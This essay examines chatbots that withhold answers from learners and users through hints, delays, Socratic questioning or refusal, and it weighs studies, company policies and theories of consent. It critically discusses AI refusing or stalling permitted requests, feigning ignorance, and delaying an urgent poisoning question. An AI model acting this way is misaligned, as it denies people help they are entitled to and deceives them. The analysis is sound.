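A school or company that still wants to withhold answers can do it in several ways, some of which leave the user much freer than others. The table orders them by how much the user has to do before she sees the answer. A delay ends by itself, a request for a first attempt ends once she types something, and a chatbot that only asks questions may never give the answer. The examples use the pupil's equation, x² − 5x + 6 = 0.

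| Form | What the pupil sees | What it should make her do | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with explanation | The roots, with a reason for each step | Follow the reasoning and compare it with her own | Reading time |
| Short delay | The same, after 30 seconds | Form a guess while she waits, then check it | The wait, and perhaps doubt about whether the tool is working |
| Request for a first attempt | "What do you get?", then the answer | Commit to an answer, so that she notices where it differs | A few minutes, or a pointless guess if she has no idea |
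| Graded hints | A weak hint, then stronger ones, then the answer | Find the missing step | Several turns, and more of them if she is struggling |
| Questions only | One question after another | Build the whole solution | The most time, with no promise of an answer |
| Refusal | "You should work this out yourself" | Do everything alone | All the help she came for |

Delay, hints and refusal don't follow a strict order of severity, since a request that accepts "no idea" as a first attempt is milder than a ten-minute delay. Designers can also combine them. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (2024) describes seven ways to add a little friction before novices can use code from an AI. In one of them, the AI asks the programmer to explain what each step has to do before it reveals that line, so the programmer still gets the program.

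### Does a pause make people think?

The mildest form withholds nothing, and designers can improve it by having the explanation address the mistake a person is likely to make. The pupil's chatbot could say that she may have expected −2 and −3 because those numbers appear in the brackets, but that x − 2 is zero when x is 2. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) found that such explanations improved people's own skill at a task more than ordinary one-sided explanations did, without making their decisions less accurate.

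In theory, a delay gives the user time to form her own view. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) tested whether waiting helps people judge an algorithm's advice in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*. Park's thesis on these experiments, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (2020), reports that people doing simple visual recognition tasks followed good algorithms more when the advice came slowly, and bad ones somewhat less. In interviews, participants said they had often used the wait to think about the task and compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

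Other people take an algorithm's slowness as a bad sign. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 participants. They judged slow predictions from algorithms less accurate and relied on them less, but judged slow predictions from humans more accurate.

With chatbots, the effect of delay on opinions may have reversed. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), participants took slower replies as a sign that the AI was deliberating, though one who waited 20 seconds wondered whether the internet had cut out. People who waited 9 or 20 seconds for an answer to begin rated it more thoughtful than people who waited 2 seconds, but the delay did not change how they used the chatbot. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes delay will make users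 more critical, because participants who waited longer gave the AI more credit and apparently did no more thinking themselves.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied delays in ordinary use. They analysed 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government site where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Congestion slowed some answers for reasons unrelated to their content. Slower answers gained no detectable credit in the votes, but each doubling of the wait made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question, from a base of about 22%. If that pattern held, going from 4 seconds to 32 would lose about 4 points. (Most of the loss came in the slowest fifth of waits, so short pauses probably cost less than this.)

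A delay on its own is therefore cheap but weak. Some people use it to think, while others look at their phones or leave.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's advice

Hospitals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt doctors' snap judgements. Researchers call such devices cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested them on people getting advice from an AI. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions but missed the right ingredient a quarter of the time.

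Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing versions made participants click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own decision first and then revise it. For comparison, some participants worked without AI.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants who saw its explanation immediately followed its advice 64% of the time, compared with 48% in the forcing versions. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% with forcing and 49% with no AI. Forcing therefore undid some of the harm from bad advice, but people would still have done better on those questions without the AI.

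Across all the questions, participants found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. The AI was wrong on 3 of every 12 questions, so forcing must have made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right, at roughly 67% instead of 72%. Buçinca and colleagues didn't test this gap, and it may be noise. If it is real, forcing loses more correct answers than it gains when the AI is wrong less than about a fifth of the time. A chatbot solving school quadratics is wrong far less often than that, so a first attempt would rarely protect the pupil from an error, and her school would need to defend it as practice.

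The three forcing versions didn't differ significantly. Only about 45 people used each one, so the experiment could have missed a real difference. Still, it gives no reason to prefer making users attempt an answer or wait 30 seconds to giving them a button that shows the answer on request.

Buçinca and colleagues also found a conflict between what helped people and what they liked. Participants who trusted their version of the system more, or wanted to use it more often, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. But average ratings for trust and preference were only slightly, and not significantly, lower with forcing, so perhaps people who trust the system follow bad advice whatever the design. Participants found the forcing versions significantly more complex.

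*Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025) found a similar split. Instructors discussed their teaching with a chatbot that asked Socratic questions and with one that gave longer, narrative replies. The typical conversation had 10 turns with the Socratic chatbot and 4 with the narrative one. Only 39% of the instructors preferred the version they credited with teaching them more, and many liked the narrative one better but said they had learned from the Socratic one. They may have been wrong about which one taught them more. A company shouldn't dismiss complaints on the grounds that users dislike what is good for them, because the users may be complaining about something useless.

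Forcing may be most helpful to people who already enjoy mental effort, who need it least. When the AI was wrong, these participants chose the right ingredient to replace and its best replacement 11% of the time with forcing, up from 2% without it. Among participants who enjoy mental effort less, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved about equally at the easier task of spotting which ingredient to replace. A school should check whether its weakest or least willing pupils gain anything from a guided mode.

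### Questions, hints and unfinished answers

Suppose someone argues that vegetarians are rude because his vegetarian neighbour is rude. An AI could explain that one example doesn't support a claim about everyone, or it could ask, "If one vegetarian is rude, does it follow that they all are?" Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, tested both approaches on 204 participants, who judged whether statements on divisive topics were logically valid. Participants were better at spotting flawed statements with questions than with explanations, even though the AI giving the explanations was always correct. According to the MIT Media Lab's project page, questions also made people more eager to verify information.

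The reader already has everything she needs to answer the question about vegetarians. The question only directs her attention to the gap, and it contains most of the explanation. This result supports asking questions when someone can see the answer once she looks in the right place, but it doesn't support having a chatbot question people about facts they have never encountered.

Yamamoto (2024), in *Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction*, tested chatbot answers that were left slightly unfinished. Japanese participants had to decide whether their city should adopt various policies. A plain chatbot described each policy, while a suggestive one added that a certain kind of person would support it and another would oppose it, without giving their reasons. Of the 300 people recruited, 282 provided usable results.

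Users of the suggestive chatbot spent 680 seconds on each policy, compared with 567 for users of the plain one, and asked 4.27 questions instead of 3.56. Their written opinions covered 47.0% of the possible perspectives on the policy, up from 42.1%. Users of a third chatbot, which just stated the supporter's and opponent's reasons in a line each, covered 47.1% and took 532 seconds, though their lead in coverage over the plain group wasn't statistically significant. It is hard to see from these figures what the hints achieved that a slightly fuller answer would not have.

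Hints are more obviously useful for factual questions. In *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025), 109 hints took participants directly from a wrong attempt to a correct one. The hints worked best when people already knew something about the concept. Participants who didn't know the words in a question saw little point in asking for a hint. Likewise, a pupil who doesn't know what "factorise" means needs someone to tell her.

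Learners seem to like hints when they have some choice about them. In the four-week design study in *Towards SocratiCode* (2026), learners preferred graded hints to immediate solutions, and one called it "a nice option" to be asked whether they wanted a hint. A participant in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) wanted an option to see the answer, "but not from the beginning". These are small design studies of people interested in learning, so they provide little evidence about people who just want working code quickly.

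Socratic help can take much more time than direct suggestions. *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* (2026) compared the two for people revising mathematics problems they had written. Revision took about twice as long with Socratic help, with a plausible range of 1.26 to 3.26 times as long. If that doubling carried over to homework, a half-hour assignment would take about an hour. Participants did not report a significantly heavier workload with Socratic help.

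### The "philosophic turn"

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, proposes that AI should help people by asking good questions instead of steering their choices. He thinks people will need AI to cope with the growing number of decisions in modern life. But if the AI frames every choice so that people pick what its designers consider best, those decisions will hardly be their own.

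Koralus takes his alternative from Socrates. If you think that a justified true belief is always knowledge, someone might ask you about a person who looks at a stopped clock at noon and correctly believes that it is noon. You will probably decide that he doesn't know the time, and change your view. Although someone else asked the question, you changed your mind for reasons you accept. Koralus wants AI to help people reach judgements they would still hold after considering the relevant questions, as a good philosophy tutor helps a student without pushing her towards the tutor's own view.

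Suppose a traveller has four minutes to catch her train and asks a chatbot which platform it leaves from. If the chatbot replies by asking how stations allocate platforms, she will miss the train. Koralus can accept that she should get a direct answer. He says that endless questioning leads to paralysis, that AI should keep the mental burden low, and that direct answers are fine where further questions wouldn't change a person's mind. Someone who has already made a careful choice can act on it without examining it again.

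His proposal therefore supports much less withholding than its emphasis on questions suggests. Reflection won't change the platform number or the roots of x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Questions are more useful when the answer depends on what the person wants. If the subscriber asks how to store his skid marks, the assistant could ask whether players will be able to replay a race, because the best method may depend on that. He may welcome the question, and the assistant would still give him the code.

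Questions can also steer people. Koralus gives the example of a food delivery app that asks, "Have you seen what's most popular today in your area?" A hurried customer may order the popular dish for fear of missing out, when he would have chosen fish if he had thought about it. Koralus therefore wants users to control how their AI systems work, which is hard to reconcile with a guided mode that a school has locked. He also worries that personalised steering is hard to criticise, because no two people see the same thing. If a chatbot secretly decides which pupils get hints and which get answers, the pupils can't easily compare how it treats them.

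### How withholding fails in use

A user who clicks through hints asks for each one within seconds of the last, trying nothing in between, until one more or less states the answer. Yamamoto saw something related when he added links that users could click to read each person's opinion. Users clicked an average of 3.55 links per policy but typed only 2.04 questions of their own, and they covered no significantly wider range of perspectives than users of the plain chatbot. A designer could require an attempt between hints, though some pupils will then enter the same arbitrary answer until the hints run out. Explaining the solution and setting a new problem may be better.

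When a user moves to another tool after an answer is withheld, the company sees only that the conversation stopped. This can make a bad guided mode look good. Suppose 100 pupils start, 40 leave at the first question, and 45 of the remaining 60 solve the next equation. The company can report a 75% success rate, although only 45% of the pupils who wanted help solved the equation using the mode. Teachers may notice that some pupils went elsewhere when those pupils hand in perfect homework they can't explain.

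When a chatbot keeps asking questions for too long, the user's replies get shorter and stop containing new steps, as in many of the Khanmigo conversations in Tennessee. The number of turns alone doesn't show this, because in ten turns a user can have a good discussion or can offer one idea and then keep answering "I don't know". After two or three replies without progress, the chatbot should explain the step the user is missing.

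An AI that pretends not to know an answer may leave no trace of this in the conversation, but a tester can detect it by asking the same question in ordinary mode. Delays easily become deceptive in the same way. In the 30-second version of the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the screen said "AI is processing the image", but the AI was simulated and its suggestions came from a prepared table. That was reasonable in an experiment, but a company that used the same message to slow down its customers would be lying to them.

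The worst failure is delay in an emergency. For example, a father whose daughter has just drunk from a bottle of paracetamol asks a chatbot how much is dangerous for a child who weighs 15 kilograms. In his hurry, he doesn't mention what happened, and the chatbot, in guided mode, asks him which factors he thinks determine a safe dose. He may then repeat the question in capital letters or close the window, and either would appear in the records, but only after the chatbot had delayed him.

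### Withholding from the wrong people

Unless a user has chosen a guided mode, a chatbot has to guess whether they would benefit from one. Suppose 30% of the people who ask for an answer are learners, meaning they would gain from working it out, and the system withholds answers from 80% of learners and 20% of everyone else. These figures are invented, but the withholding rates would be respectable for a guess based on a few typed lines.

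Of 1,000 people, 300 are learners and 700 are not. The system withholds answers from 80% of the learners (240 people) and 20% of the others (140 people), or 380 people in total. About 37% of the people who don't get an answer are therefore not learners. If withholding benefits each of the 240 learners equally and harms each of the 140 others equally, it does more good than harm only if the harm to each person is less than about 1.7 times the benefit to each learner (240/140).

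The result depends heavily on who uses the tool. If 90% of the people asking were learners, as might be true of a homework site, the share of mistakes would fall to about 3%. If 10% were learners, which seems more likely for a paid coding assistant, it would rise to 69%.

An override makes these mistakes less harmful. In the original example, suppose 90% of the 140 non-learners and 30% of the 240 learners use it. That leaves 14 non-learners and 168 learners without an immediate answer, so non-learners make up about 8% of that group. However, 72 learners skip an exercise that would have helped them.

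An assistant that remembers more about its user will still have this problem. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* predicts that future assistants will help people with general goals such as "I want to be smarter". A user who tells an assistant that in January may still want a quick answer in March.

### Rules for a tool that withholds

1. **Use the mildest form that works.** A company should begin with an answer and a good explanation, and move down the table only if people do better on an unaided test with the next form. Ratings won't settle this. On compar:IA, Chen and colleagues found that the same stored text won 57% of its decisive votes when it unfolded on the screen and 29% when it appeared all at once, so people can change their opinion of an answer without a word of it changing.

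2. **Say openly that an answer is being held back.** For the pupil, the chatbot could write, "I can solve this, but your school has asked me to start with hints." She then knows that an answer exists, who made the decision and whom to complain to. A deliberate delay needs a similar message, with the number of seconds left.

3. **Offer an override.** It should be visible beside the question and work the first time, without asking for a reason. For an adult, it should be there from the start. A school might show it only after a first attempt, provided that "I don't know" counts as an attempt. (Whether a school may remove it altogether depends on whose consent is needed.)

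4. **Exempt urgent requests.** Because urgent questions don't always look urgent, the exemption has to cover whole subjects, such as medicines, poisoning and first aid. Suppose only one in 1,000 questions about doses comes from someone in the father's position, and the rest come from students. Withholding is then worth it only if the harm to his child is less than 999 times the benefit of one exercise to one student, and a delay in treating a poisoned child could easily be worse than that. The chatbot should tell him at once to call a poison centre or the emergency services, and give whatever reliable information it has about the dose. A nursing student who asks the same thing for homework will get the same reply, and can practise on the next calculation.

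## Whose consent counts, and what they consent to

An adult who types "give me a hint, not the answer" has agreed to go without the answer, so a chatbot that complies isn't overriding the user's wishes. In most cases where a chatbot withholds an answer, the consent is weaker. The user may have turned on a guided mode last month and forgotten about it, her mother may have chosen the setting, or the company may only believe that she would agree if she thought about it.

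The philosophers Gerald Dworkin and Joel Feinberg disagreed about which kinds of consent can justify paternalism. In his 1972 essay *Paternalism*, Dworkin argued that consent is the only acceptable way to decide which paternalism is justified, but he included consent that rational people would give and consent that a child may give years later. Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), gave much more weight to what a person actually and voluntarily chooses, even if others find the choice unreasonable.

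The table sets out five grounds on which someone might claim a user's consent, and what each would need.

| Ground | Knowing that answers will be held back | Knowing why | Being able to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice for this request | She asks for it herself | She has her own reason | She asks for the answer |
| Standing consent to a mode | She knows when she turns it on, and can see later that it is still on | She knows what the mode is for and which requests it covers | She turns it off |
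| Proxy consent | The parent or school knows, and tells her | Both know | The proxy can change the setting, and she can ask for that |
| Hypothetical consent | Nobody has asked her, so the company has to tell her | The reason must be one she would accept | She can reject the company's guess about her |
| Later approval | She learns afterwards what the tool withheld | She learns the reason and the result | Too late for this answer, but she can stop the next one |

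### A choice made now and a choice made last month

Consent is easiest to get right for a single request. Feinberg thought the standard for a voluntary choice should rise with the harm a person risks and how hard it is to undo. A patient who refuses a blood transfusion may have to show that she understands what will happen. An adult learner who asks for the roots of a quadratic risks missing one exercise, and she can do another, so "just tell me" should be enough.

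Standing consent is harder to judge because people turn on a mode with particular requests in mind. A student who chose a guided mode for calculus has not obviously agreed to use it when asking for train times.

She may also change her mind. Dworkin's example is Odysseus, who wants to hear the Sirens without steering his ship onto the rocks. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to untie him. When they ignore him, they are carrying out his own decision. A student could do something similar by telling her chatbot not to give her any answers until eight o'clock, however much she begs.

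Odysseus told his crew exactly which orders to ignore, knew the danger would end once they passed the island, and had good reason to think the Sirens' song would ruin his judgement. A student who asked an AI system to withhold answers, then begs for one at half past seven, may only have learned that her homework is due at eight. Unless she said in advance that even a deadline shouldn't count, her new instruction is better evidence of what she wants than her old one. If the system waited ten minutes and then gave her the answer if she still wanted it, she could find out whether the wish lasts without being locked out.

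Leaving a default setting unchanged is even weaker evidence of consent. Suppose 5 students in 100 turn on a guided mode that starts switched off, and 60 in 100 leave it on when it starts switched on. If the two groups are alike, about 5 want the mode, 40 don't, and 55 keep whichever setting they are given. A company that says 60% of students consented is counting 55 who would have kept ordinary chat if that had been the default. Their inaction is evidence of consent only if they knew about the setting and could have changed it quickly.

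### Parents, and a chatbot for teenagers

Users can be placed in the teenage version of ChatGPT without choosing it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on 18 August, says this happens automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the company's system estimates that they are under 18. Adults whom the system misjudges can leave by verifying their age, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*.

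Study Mode may withhold an answer from a teenager because of a decision by her, her parents or OpenAI. She or her parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in Study Mode. If she sets the hours herself, she is roughly in the position of Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast. If her parents set them, they have given proxy consent, which is consent on her behalf.

OpenAI has also added "responsible homework reminders", which are meant to recognise when a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut through an assignment and redirect her to Study Mode. ABP Live's *5 ChatGPT Features Parents Should Know About Their Teens' Homework* gives the example of a teenager who asks for a history assignment to be written. The chatbot would encourage her to pick out the main arguments and develop the response herself. OpenAI presents the reminders as part of the teenage version, not something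 that she or her parents turn on, so this withholding rests on the company's judgement alone. The reminder is only a suggestion if she can dismiss it and carry on, but otherwise OpenAI is refusing her an answer that her own parents may have been happy for her to have.

Parents are fairly good proxies because they know the child, care how she does, and can change the setting quickly. eWeek reports that they don't get access to her chats, so a mother who wants to know whether Study Mode is helping has to ask her daughter, which is probably a good thing.

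It is less clear that parents know what they are agreeing to. OpenAI tells them that its early evaluation of tools like Study Mode has shown "promising gains in student performance", but in the announcement it doesn't say how large the gains were or what it compared Study Mode with. A parent who hears that a mode works better than copying answers might reasonably switch it on, then reconsider after hearing that a full explanation might work as well.

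### Schools, and a choice between AI and no search engine

In *Building AI tailored for education, with educators in the lead* (June 2026), Mennuti described Google's school tools as keeping teachers in charge of how technology adds value. In August, Google (2026) extended the Gemini tab in Google Classroom to students of all ages whose administrators had already granted them access. Earlier that year, the company had surprised many school districts by turning Gemini on for all students by default, according to Chalkbeat, an American education news site.

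Google then changed course, announcing in autumn 2026 that Gemini would be off by default in Classroom. When a school turned it on, it would run in Guided Learning mode, and students wouldn't be able to switch back to ordinary Gemini within Classroom. Guided Learning would also replace the AI summaries above Google Search results for students on school accounts. Google planned to test the changes in a small group of American schools before a wider release early the next year.

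Schools that want no AI will have to give up Google Search. Chris Phillips, who runs Google's education business, told Chalkbeat that AI is too deeply integrated into Search to turn off, and that a school uncomfortable with this can "have the choice to not have search on at all". Lila Byock, who founded the campaign group Schools Beyond Screens, called the policy "bullying". Eisha Buch of Common Sense Media, an advocacy group, called it a "choice that isn't really a choice" and thinks Google could let schools turn off the AI summaries and keep Search.

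Buch seems right that a school's acceptance will reveal very little. A head teacher who thinks AI will harm her pupils and one who thinks it will transform their learning will both keep Search, because pupils need to look things up. Someone reading the list of participating schools couldn't tell the two apart. Google's technical explanation, if correct, would make the policy less cynical, but it wouldn't make either head teacher's acceptance a sign of approval.

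Still, the critics want less AI, and they aren't complaining that Google will withhold answers. Even a school that dislikes the arrangement might prefer guided questions to finished answers if it must have one or the other. Google has narrowed that choice too, since a school can't give its older pupils ordinary Gemini inside Classroom. On a personal account, by contrast, "people can choose a Guided Learning path", as Google's *AI and learning* puts it.

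The arrangement gives students something else to consent to, because teachers will be able to read their chats to see how they approach a problem and what they ask. Someone should tell students this before they start typing. The access helps with one weakness of a locked mode, since a teacher who sees a pupil stuck on the same step for six turns can help. But a pupil who knows that her teacher may read the chat might stop asking questions she finds embarrassing.

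A school might also agree to a mode that doesn't work as the school expects. Reviewers at Common Sense Media found that students could get the original version of Guided Learning to complete homework and essays. Google says the Classroom version is more rigorous. A school that consents to a guided mode on a pupil's behalf should test it with a real worksheet, since the reason for consenting disappears if the pupil can still get the mode to do the work.

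### How much say a pupil should have

Under the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, children who can form their own views have a right to express them on matters that affect them, and adults must give those views weight according to the child's age and maturity. English medical law goes further in some cases, since the 1985 *Gillick* ruling lets children under 16 consent to treatment themselves if they understand enough about it. Neither rule was written for homework, but it would be strange to give children a say in their medical care and not in whether a chatbot asks them questions instead of giving answers.

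Adults may still decide some things for a child. In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), Feinberg argued that they hold some of her rights in trust until she is old enough to use them, and wrong her if they close off choices she should be able to make later. A girl who drops mathematics at 12 loses careers she has never heard of. This is a good reason to make her learn algebra, but a much weaker reason to teach it in any particular way, because reading one worked solution won't close off a career.

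In *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, OpenAI promises to deal with teenagers by "neither condescending to them nor treating them as adults". That sounds sensible, but the version launched in August covers both 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds, who have little in common as learners.

A child of 8 probably needs only a simple explanation of why the computer gives her clues. By 13, she should be able to choose some of her study hours and complain to a person who can change the setting. At 15, she could help decide which subjects the mode covers, and get an answer after one honest attempt. At 17, she should normally control the mode herself, and her school should need a specific reason, such as assessed coursework, to take that control away. At 18, the decision is hers, though a university can still make unaided work a condition of a course she has chosen.

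These ages are rough, and understanding matters more. An adult could ask the pupil what the mode does, what its drawbacks are for her, and what she might miss by taking the answer. A 14-year-old who can explain this has a better claim to the switch than a 16-year-old who can't. Requiring the pupil to make the *right* decision would be a mistake, because she would then have control only while she agreed with the school.

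A school can remove the override from a younger pupil's screen without leaving her powerless, as long as an adult she can reach during the task can give her the answer. If she does her homework at nine in the evening and the only adult who can give it is an administrator who reads email on weekdays, the school should leave the override in.

### Approval on reflection in the companies' rules

Dworkin thought that rational people would agree to some limits on their own choices as a kind of insurance against bad decisions. They would agree most readily to limits that secure goods useful in almost any plan of life. He gave health as an example, and noted that people defend compulsory education in the same way. Being able to reason with numbers will help a pupil whether she becomes a nurse or a carpenter.

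The argument is weaker for a subscriber who wants code that makes skid marks fade. Many people live good lives without understanding graphics code. Whether he would agree to a lesson depends on his aims, and he could rationally decide that it isn't worth an afternoon.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, reaches almost the same conclusion. It describes acceptable forms of reliance as "those that a person would endorse on reflection". This standard, reflective endorsement, depends on what a person would approve of after considering her own aims and the relevant facts, rather than on what she wants at the moment. In the company's example, which resembles the subscriber's case, someone who asks for a piece of code might not want to learn how to write it. Anthropic adds that the situation is different if the person has said she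 wants to improve her skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest.

The second exception could let a good deal of paternalism back in. Suppose a user asks for the same ten-line function five times in a week. A model might infer that his dependence is bad for him, that he is tired, or that he has five projects. Elsewhere in the constitution, Anthropic says it wants Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing "without being paternalistic or dishonest" and to respect their right to decide matters within their own lives. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks unwise, Claude can voice its concern but should try to fix it his way. By the same reasoning, a doubtful inference about dependence would justify offering to explain the function, but not refusing to write it.

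Users may not get even this if they reach Claude through the product of another company, which Anthropic calls an operator. Operators can restrict what Claude does, and Claude should generally follow an unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it. In Anthropic's example, an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather, and Claude complies, as a new employee would. A coding company could presumably tell Claude to set exercises and give a legitimate reason, such as running a programming school. So the subscriber's protection depends mostly on whether the company told him what he was buying.

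OpenAI's published statements are less specific about this kind of reliance. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's equivalent document, includes the aim of deploying models that "empower developers and users". That aim doesn't settle whether to give a user a finished racing game or a lesson in programming, since either could empower him, depending on whether he just wants the game or wants to write the next one alone. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that OpenAI intends to optimise for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does them no good. A chatbot that stretched out a homework question to keep a student talking would go against that intention. OpenAI also rules out encouraging emotional dependence in teenagers, but a girl who copies her algebra from a chatbot every night may rely on it without having any feelings about it.

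### When users approve of what they later regret

Both companies have a reason not to rely on what users like at the moment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 to find those in which the AI could lead people away from the truth or from their own values. They used software that groups and summarises conversations so that researchers don't have to read them. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

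A small model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical work. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks:

- **Reality distortion**, in which the AI might give someone false beliefs, for instance by confirming that her family is spying on her.
- **Value judgement distortion**, in which she leaves it to the AI to decide what is right or wrong.
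- **Action distortion**, in which the AI makes personal decisions for her, such as scripting every message to a boyfriend.

On a test set, over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, and the researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

Severe risks were rare. The most common, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives the rate for action distortion as 1 in 6,000. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted and the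 user had sent. In 0.018% of conversations they found signs of harmful action, and in 0.048% they found signs that the user had adopted a false belief. These rates are probably underestimates, since people who regret something don't usually go back and tell the chatbot.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 exchanges that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For each of the three risks, conversations where the risk was moderate or severe got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average where there were signs that users had already acted against their own values. These users often expressed regret, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs, some of whom acted on them, still gave a higher share of thumbs up than average.

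So a thumbs up is poor evidence that a user would approve on reflection. The people who had seen a bad result disapproved, which is some support for asking users later instead. But the people with false beliefs show that waiting isn't enough, because someone who never learns that her belief is false will stay grateful for it. If a pupil is pleased with her guided mode at the end of term, her approval doesn't mean much until she has seen what marks she gets without it.

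The ratings are limited evidence because users chose whether to give one, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Training on people's preferences may also do less damage than the raw ratings suggest. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to lead an AI to take over someone's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used a preference model to select among them. Companies use such models in training to predict which replies people would prefer. Selecting replies this way did not change the rate of bad replies much.

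A company can't use this study to defend withholding code. Sharma and colleagues say that losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering, and give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* takes the loss of cognitive skills more seriously, as a danger of badly aligned AI. Sharma and colleagues' first filter would also probably have excluded a request for skid marks as a technical conversation. They also worry about an AI that substitutes its own values for the user's, "however well-intentioned". A coding assistant that decides a man should care about understanding his game comes uncomfortably close to doing that.

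### Do people want their answers withheld?

Whether users seem to consent to having answers withheld depends on whom one asks and how. In the design studies, the people who liked graded hints had all joined research on learning, whereas most Turkish pupils with the plain chatbot just asked it for answers. In Tennessee, students made little use of a tutor that held answers back.

Low use doesn't necessarily mean refusal. Some of the Tennessee students may have already understood the exercises or preferred to ask the teacher. A teenager might also resent a guided mode at first and later be glad of it. TechRadar's *Not every student has someone at home who can help* predicts that the homework reminders will be the most important part of ChatGPT for Teens and the part that annoys teenagers most.

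A survey's result could also depend heavily on its wording. More students would probably say yes to "Should AI help students to think for themselves?" than to "Should a chatbot refuse to answer a question you have asked it?", though both might describe the same mode. The surveys about medical test results had a similar problem. A useful survey would describe one request, state how much longer it takes to work out the answer, and ask students what they would choose in that case.

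Companies have better data than this. They can count how many users turn on a guided mode without being prompted, how many leave it halfway through a problem, and how many come back the following week. OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT for Teens includes none of these numbers for Study Mode. The number of students who come back would be especially helpful, because those students know what the mode is like.

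### Can designers approve their own policies?

Hypothetical consent allows the party that needs the consent to decide what the user would agree to, a problem the other grounds mostly avoid. A company first decides what an informed user would know. It can include the studies in which people who delegated their work learned less, and leave out the twenty minutes the exercise takes. Then it decides what a rational user would care about. The resulting imaginary user agrees with the product team, and the company can dismiss a real user's complaints as uninformed.

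One reply is that when the company claims subscribers would be glad of the lesson on reflection, it is making a prediction it can check. It can wait a month, tell them what the tool withheld and why, and ask whether they are glad. This is better than imagining their answers, but it only works if the company does it carefully, which includes asking the people who left the mode as well as those who stayed.

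Paternalistic treatment can also cause people to approve of it. In a 1959 experiment, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills found that women who went through an embarrassing initiation to join a discussion group liked the group more than women who got in easily, though the discussion was deliberately dull. People who have struggled to solve a quadratic equation may likewise tell themselves that the effort was worth it. Dworkin's account of parental paternalism has the same weakness. He described it as a wager that the child will later see the point of it, but parents also shape the adult who makes that judgment.

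The company could test the prediction by giving half of a group of volunteers hints and the other half explained answers, then showing everyone how they did on an unaided test and letting them choose a mode for the next month. If most people in both groups choose hints, the prediction has held up fairly well. If each group sticks with what it had, their approval is mostly habit. The company should also state in advance what result would make it drop the policy and let an outsider see the figures, so that it can't easily explain away a bad result.

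Even if 80% of subscribers turn out to be grateful, that wouldn't show that a particular subscriber consents, and the other 20% paid for the same product. Doctors act on what an unconscious patient would probably want because they can't ask her. A subscriber can be asked, and it would take him two seconds to answer "Do you want the code, or help writing it?" Surveys of past users are a good way to choose which mode to suggest, but a poor substitute for his reply.

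### Who has to agree in the two cases

The subscriber asked for code, so he hasn't agreed to a lesson on this occasion. He hasn't given standing consent either, unless the company told him plainly before he paid that the assistant sometimes sets exercises. A sentence on page 14 of the terms of service wouldn't be enough, because a reasonable customer would want to know that his coding tool may decline to write code. A British doctor can't hide a material risk in a leaflet for much the same reason. No parent or school can consent for the subscriber. If he used the tool at work, his employer could restrict it as a term of his job, but that wouldn't be consenting on his behalf to what is good for his mind.

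The company can then only guess what he would endorse. He may well thank it one day, as people sometimes thank a friend who refused to lend them money. But he has already told the company what he wants now. It should give him the code, and it can offer to explain it or to let him write the next function himself. Accepting that offer would be all the consent the company needs.

The pupil's parents and school can consent on her behalf to a guided mode for algebra, provided they have looked at what it does and can turn it off. Their consent for algebra doesn't cover her other questions. They should tell her that the chatbot can solve the equation, why it starts with questions, and whether her teacher reads the chat. If she is stuck, she should be able to get the answer from someone the same evening.

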